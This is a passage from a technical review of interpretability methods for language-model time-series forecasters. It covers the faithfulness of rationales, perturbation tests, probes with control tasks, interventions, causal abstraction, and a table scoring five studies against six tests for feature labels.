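In one case TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated the ranges of two series as 14 and 7.29, but then treated the second as larger, and its answer matched this mistake. The reasoning is wrong but could still be faithful, because the mistaken comparison may have led to the answer. Similarly, a model that misreads the building's peak as 92 may base its forecast on 92. Its explanation would be useless as a description of the building but could still describe accurately how the model made the forecast. Xu and colleagues add that unsupported conclusions are especially hard to detect in forecasting,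 because nobody knows the outcome yet.

Chen and colleagues changed only the input series in the prompt to find out what the forecasts depend on. They report the mean absolute scaled error, which is the mean absolute error divided by a measure of how much the history varies.

| Input | TimeOmni-1 | Time-MQA | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original series | 1.74 | 2.26 | 2.65 |
| Same values in random order | 1.93 | 2.29 | 3.00 |
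| Every value replaced by the mean | 1.32 | 2.11 | 2.60 |
| A series from another example | 26.85 | 23.38 | 36.11 |

The systems clearly use the level of the series, since their error becomes enormous when they receive another person's series. Trends and cycles matter much less to their accuracy. Shuffling the series to remove them raised the error by 1% to 13%, and replacing the series with its mean lowered it. These averages are a reason to doubt a rationale that attributes an accurate forecast to the daily cycle.

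These results don't refute a stated cause in a particular case, however. With a constant input, nearly all forecasts moved closer to the mean of the history, so the ups and downs of the original series had been influencing them, often for the worse. A stated cause can be real and still make the forecast less accurate. To check a rationale that mentions a cycle, one would remove the cycle from the input and see whether it also disappears from the forecast. Chen and colleagues didn't link the changes in the forecasts to individual rationales.

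Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, came closer to such a test, though with forecasts of news events instead of numeric series. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt of a model with 8 billion parameters. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between two runs on the same prompt. They measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, which could miss a small but decisive edit, such as an added "not". The reasoning more often disclosed the influence of misleading articles that the researchers inserted. The model both accepted and cited these articles in 81% of questions.

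Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger model answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer it usually reached after reasoning, so the written reasoning may have had little influence on those answers. Time-R1 performed only slightly worse without reasoning, which is consistent with this result, but the version without reasoning was also trained differently.

In the building example, one could lower yesterday's six o'clock peak from 72 to 60 and run the model again, much as one would remove an article. If the forecast for tomorrow evening dropped by 12 while the rationale still cited only the usual peak at six, the rationale would have left out the reading that determined the forecast.

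## Tests that show whether a label is right

A user can check a rationale by editing the reading it cites and running the model again. A label on something inside the model is harder to check. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the hidden states of a language model that continues series written as digits, and calls it "upward slope". The label implies that hidden states lie further along the direction when the series rises, that no other description fits as well, and that the model uses the direction to set the slope of its continuation. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, so the label has to pass several tests. The table lists six, roughly from least to most demanding.

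| Test | What the researcher needs to find | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New series | The label predicts activity on series in which slope, level, seasonality and noise vary independently | A property that happened to go along with slope in the original data |
| Rival labels | Other labels predict the activity less well | One of several descriptions that fit equally well |
| Readout | A probe beats control tasks, a random-weight control and the raw series | A probe that works out the answer itself, or digits that any network would carry over |
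| Effect | An intervention changes the forecast in the direction and by the amount the label implies | Information that the model holds but doesn't use |
| Comparison interventions | Random directions and plain reconstruction don't have this effect | Changes that any disturbance would cause |
| Side effects | Other properties of the forecast stay the same | A direction that changes slope along with much else |

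### New series

The activity of a direction is how far a hidden state extends along it. In real data, rising stretches tend to end on a high reading, so a direction that tracks the last reading will look like one that tracks slope. A researcher can separate the two by building series from every combination of, say, three slopes, two levels, a daily cycle or none, and low or high noise. That makes 24 kinds of series. Two of them, without cycle or noise, are:

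- 36, 38, 40, 42, 44, which rises around a level of 40
- 64, 62, 60, 58, 56, which falls around a level of 60

The rising series ends at 44 and the falling series ends at 56. A direction that represents upward slope should therefore be more active on the rising series, while one that represents the last reading would be more active on the falling series.

On a straight line, any two of the average, the slope and the last reading determine the third. If the average stays at 40, a steeper rise means a higher last reading, so the researcher needs another set of series that all end on the same reading.

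Synthetic data made for another purpose may not be suitable for testing a label. Piskorz and colleagues varied the scale, level and noise of their series separately, but only one of their seven functions has a lasting trend, and that trend always rises. This didn't prevent them from predicting Llama's forecasts, but it would make it harder to test a label for slope.

Interpretability researchers already score predictions of this kind for language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described the passages on which a neuron was most active. Using only this description, it then sorted 20 new passages by whether the neuron was active. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted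 text about equally well. Guessing would give 50%. In a version for time series, the examples where the neuron is silent would need to include near misses, such as flat series at a high level. If they were all low and flat, the label "high reading" would score as well as "upward slope".

### Rival labels

The most useful alternative labels make the same predictions as the original label on ordinary data. In the invented building, "upward slope" and "breakfast time" coincide on every working day, so only a series that rises at another hour can separate them. For each label, the researcher writes down how active the direction should be on each test series, then compares the labels' prediction errors.

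Choosing the best label and testing it on the same series makes luck look like success. Suppose a wrong label has a 5% chance of passing some threshold. With ten independent wrong labels, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Mishra gave each Chronos feature whichever of ten labels it correlated with most, and does not report checking the labels on separate time series.

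### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for slope, like the one for Llama's coming forecast, may do part of the calculation itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much the probe contributes. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with this task. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as

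$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy only from the linear probe's 97.2% to 97.3%, but it lets the probe memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its result is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by switching off random units during training, didn't reliably help. Hewitt and Liang conclude that hidden layers with hundreds of units are larger than necessary, and the probes for Llama's coming forecast had 512 units.

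Hewitt and Liang also found that a less selective probe, one with a large hidden layer, often tagged company names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural. They suspect that the probe combined two clues, that the word is a name and that it ends in "s", into a distinction ELMo may not make. A flexible probe for slope could similarly combine an early and a late reading that the model never compares.

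Probes for forecasts predict numbers, so they need a measure based on error instead of accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses

$$\text{error reduction} = 1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}},$$

where the control task has the same target values in random order. This is a weak control for a series. Nothing in the readings predicts a shuffled slope, so on held-out series a probe can do no better than guess the average. Its mean squared error is then the variance of the slopes, and the formula gives the ordinary R² again.

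A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would assign a random slope to each possible last reading. For example, every series ending in 60 might get a slope of 3 and every series ending in 61 a slope of −7. A probe that predicts these slopes on new series must have identified the last reading and memorised the slope assigned to it.

The right control depends on the shortcut available to the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A researcher probing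 for slope in a load that rises mostly in the morning could likewise shuffle slopes only among series that end at the same hour.

Low selectivity can come from the hidden states rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reached 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't help with a random task. If they identify each word clearly, any assignment of labels to words becomes easier to learn. Hidden states for a digit series may identify the latest digits just as clearly, so selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes than for judging the model.

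### Random weights and the raw series

A near tie in accuracy between a trained model and its random-weight control is hard to interpret on its own. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified 96.6% of parts of speech from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

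The raw series is an even harder standard for some properties. The slope of the best-fitting line through five readings is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{-2y_1-y_2+y_4+2y_5}{10}.$$

For 36, 38, 40, 42, 44 this gives a slope of 20/10 = 2. Since the formula is a weighted sum, a linear probe on the raw readings can learn it exactly for series of a fixed length. A probe on the hidden states can't beat that perfect score, so a label for slope can't pass this part of the test. The label may still be right, but evidence that the model computed the slope has to come from interventions. The comparison is more informative for properties that are harder to calculate from the readings, such as the type of measurement in the audit of Toto.

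### An invented case

In an invented example, a linear probe predicts slope from a language model's hidden states with an R² of 0.92 on held-out series. The same kind of probe reaches 0.88 on a copy of the model with random weights. Training reduced the unexplained variance from 12% to 8%, but a probe could already predict most of the variation in slope from an untrained network. The result is therefore little evidence that the model learned to represent slope, and no evidence that it uses the direction the probe found.

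To test whether the model uses it, the researcher needs to know how large an effect to expect. One way is to edit the readings so that the series rises 2 kilowatts per hour faster but ends on the same reading. The model's forecast for five hours ahead then goes up by 10 kilowatts. This measured change is a better standard than extending the line by hand, because a model may flatten trends in its forecasts.

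Next, the researcher restores the original readings and shifts the hidden states along the direction until the probe's estimate of the slope rises by 2. If the label is right, the forecast for five hours ahead should again go up by 10. It goes up by 8. Shifts of the same length in random directions raise it by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The measured effect is

$$\frac{8-0.5}{1} = 7.5$$

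standard deviations above the random average, so an arbitrary shift of this size is very unlikely to explain it. The model's forecast does depend on something along this direction, and the effect has the right sign and 80% of the expected size. This is much stronger evidence for the label than the gap between 0.92 and 0.88.

It still doesn't establish that the direction represents slope, because raising the level of the whole forecast could also add 8 at the fifth hour. The other hours would show the difference:

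| Rise in the forecast, by hours ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the label | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| A slope effect at 80% strength | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8 |
| A level effect | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the forecast rose by about 8 at every hour, the researcher should drop "upward slope" and try "higher level". If the rise grew from hour to hour, the label would pass this test, but the researcher would still have to check that the size of the daily cycle and the spread of the model's samples had not changed. If the spread doubled, the direction would affect uncertainty as well as slope, and the label would be incomplete.

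The missing 2 kilowatts also need an explanation. The model may represent slope in other directions too, or the probe's direction may differ slightly from the one the model uses. Repeating the experiment with a probe trained on different series would help check the second possibility.

Random directions are also a weak comparison. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, the typical cosine similarity between two random directions is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a random shift barely moves the state along any direction the model uses. Cacioli's ratio of 4.1 for number size also comes from a comparison with ten random directions. A stricter comparison would use shifts equal to the difference between two real hidden states whose series have the same slope but different levels or noise. If such shifts raised the forecast by 6, an effect of 8 would be much weaker evidence for the label.

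If the direction came from a sparse autoencoder, the researcher would also have to subtract the effect of plain reconstruction. If reconstruction alone raised the forecast by 3 kilowatts, only 5 of the 8 kilowatts would be due to the feature.

### Interchange interventions

In the invented case, the researcher chooses the length of the shift. An interchange intervention instead replaces part of a hidden state with the same part from a run on another input. Researchers can use this to test a whole algorithm, not just one label. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model forecasts the next value by adding the slope to the last reading. For 30, 32, 34 this algorithm gives 34 + 2 = 36, and for 80, 90, 100 it gives 100 + 10 = 110.

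The researcher runs the model on 30, 32, 34, but replaces the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the slope with the same part from the run on 80, 90, 100. The new forecast indicates what that part contains:

| Content of the replaced part | Forecast after the swap |
|---|---|
| The slope | 34 + 10 = 44 |
| The last reading | 100 + 2 = 102 |
| The finished forecast | 110 |
| Nothing that affects the forecast | 36 |

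Swaps can also distinguish algorithms that give nearly the same forecasts on ordinary series. A model might multiply the last reading by the latest growth ratio instead of adding the slope. It would then forecast 34 × 34/32, or 36.1, close to the 36 that adding the slope gives. With the ratio 100/90 swapped in, it would forecast 37.8, whereas adding the swapped-in slope of 10 would give 44.

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind such tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping links the network's hidden states to the algorithm's intermediate values, and interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Researchers usually estimate whether this holds with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Because a network may spread the slope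 over many coordinates, they often train the mapping, commonly as a rotation of the hidden state that gathers the slope into a few coordinates.

### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

The trained mapping can weaken the test if it is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Two of these assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that, in each layer, every possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.

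A flexible enough mapping can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the hidden state, find the value the algorithm would compute for it, and return a hidden state that leads to the required output. The mapping, rather than the network, then implements the algorithm. In the slope example, such a mapping could produce 44 after the swap even if the model had never computed a slope.

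Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy with a non-linear mapping was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. A linear mapping gave nearly perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model.

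The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, so it is less damaging than it may sound. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, one algorithm, which copies the first part of the input, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of mapping, although they suspect that their non-linear mapping was too small. Linear mappings also avoid the problem, but they miss anything the network represents non-linearly, and nobody has a principled rule for how flexible a mapping may be.

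*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model represents non-linearly, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. The digit circles that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B are consistent with this, because a linear mapping can isolate the two coordinates that a circle needs.

For forecasting models, it is therefore reasonable to start with a linear mapping and to treat success with a more flexible one as weak evidence until it passes two checks. The flexible mapping should work on series outside its training data, and the same procedure should fail on a copy of the model with random weights. Even a linear mapping can overfit if it has thousands of weights and few training examples, as Cacioli's probe for 26 numbers did.

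### States the model never reaches

Interventions can also mislead by pushing a model into states that no input would produce. In the model trained on children's stories, one neuron was active when a character was hungry. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina set this neuron to −5 times its activity, which made "eat" much less likely and "spin" and "wonder" more likely. This result fits the label, but the model turns negative activity into zero, so no story could have put the neuron in that state. The later layers may have reacted to the extreme value as well as to the loss of the hunger signal. Setting the neuron to zero would have kept it within its normal range.

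It therefore helps to vary the size of an intervention. If the invented slope shift raises the forecast by 8, half the shift should raise it by about 4. An effect that appears only at very large shifts may come from damage to the model. Cacioli used four intervention strengths and found that the effect changed steadily with strength in the early layers but stayed flat in the late ones.

Interchange interventions reduce the problem because the replacement values come from real runs. The combination can still be impossible, though, if the model stores the same information more than once. Suppose a model keeps two copies of the slope, both equal to 2, and a researcher knows about only one. The outcome depends on how the later layers combine them:

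| Later layers use | Slope after raising one copy to 10 | After setting one copy to 0 | After setting both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the copies | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| The larger copy | 10 | 2 | 0 |

If a model stores two copies of a slope of 10 and an intervention changes only one of them to 2, the result is a state that no ordinary series produces. If later layers average the copies, the slope they use falls by 4 instead of the expected 8, and the researcher could underestimate how much the model relies on slope. If later layers use the larger copy, the intervention has no effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature plays no role.

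Removing features in groups can reveal such backups, and so can keeping only the features being tested and removing everything else. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina did both for 11 neurons that help their model complete "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". The probability of "eat" was still 95% of its normal value when they set all other MLP neurons to zero, but it fell to 20% when they set only the 11 neurons to zero. If the rest of the model had contained a full backup, the probability would have stayed high in the second test too. However, setting thousands of neurons to zero creates a state that never occurs in normal use, so both approaches still need comparison interventions.

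### How the main studies do on the six tests

The table shows how five studies from earlier sections did on these tests. "Passed" and "failed" apply only to the models and data in each study, and "not run" means the paper reports no such test. Cacioli's interventions affect a model's comparisons of quantities rather than its forecasts. XForecast's result for new series measures how well a reader predicted the forecasts.

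None of the five studies in the table measured side effects, and only Cacioli changed hidden states in a chosen direction. Mishra's removals changed the forecasts, but CRPS doesn't measure whether a forecast moved in the way a label implies. Studies outside the table have run some of the missing tests. For example, the audit of Toto tested both readout and effect.

| Study and label | New series | Rival labels | Readout | Effect | Comparison interventions | Side effects |
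|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piskorz and colleagues: Llama-2's coming forecast | Passed on synthetic series, less accurate on real ones | Not run | Passed against simple rules on the raw series; other controls not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Cacioli: size of a number in Llama-3-8B | Not run | Passed against linear spacing and number of digits | Not run | Direction passed in layer 5; amount not run | Passed in layer 5, weak in layer 23 | Not run |
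| Sun, Qian and Tsang: words nearest to Time-LLM's prototypes | Not run | Failed against unrelated words | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Mishra: features in Chronos | Not run | Not run on separate series | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Aksu and colleagues (XForecast): explanations in words | Passed on series generated to fit the explanation | Passed against explanations of random forecasts | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
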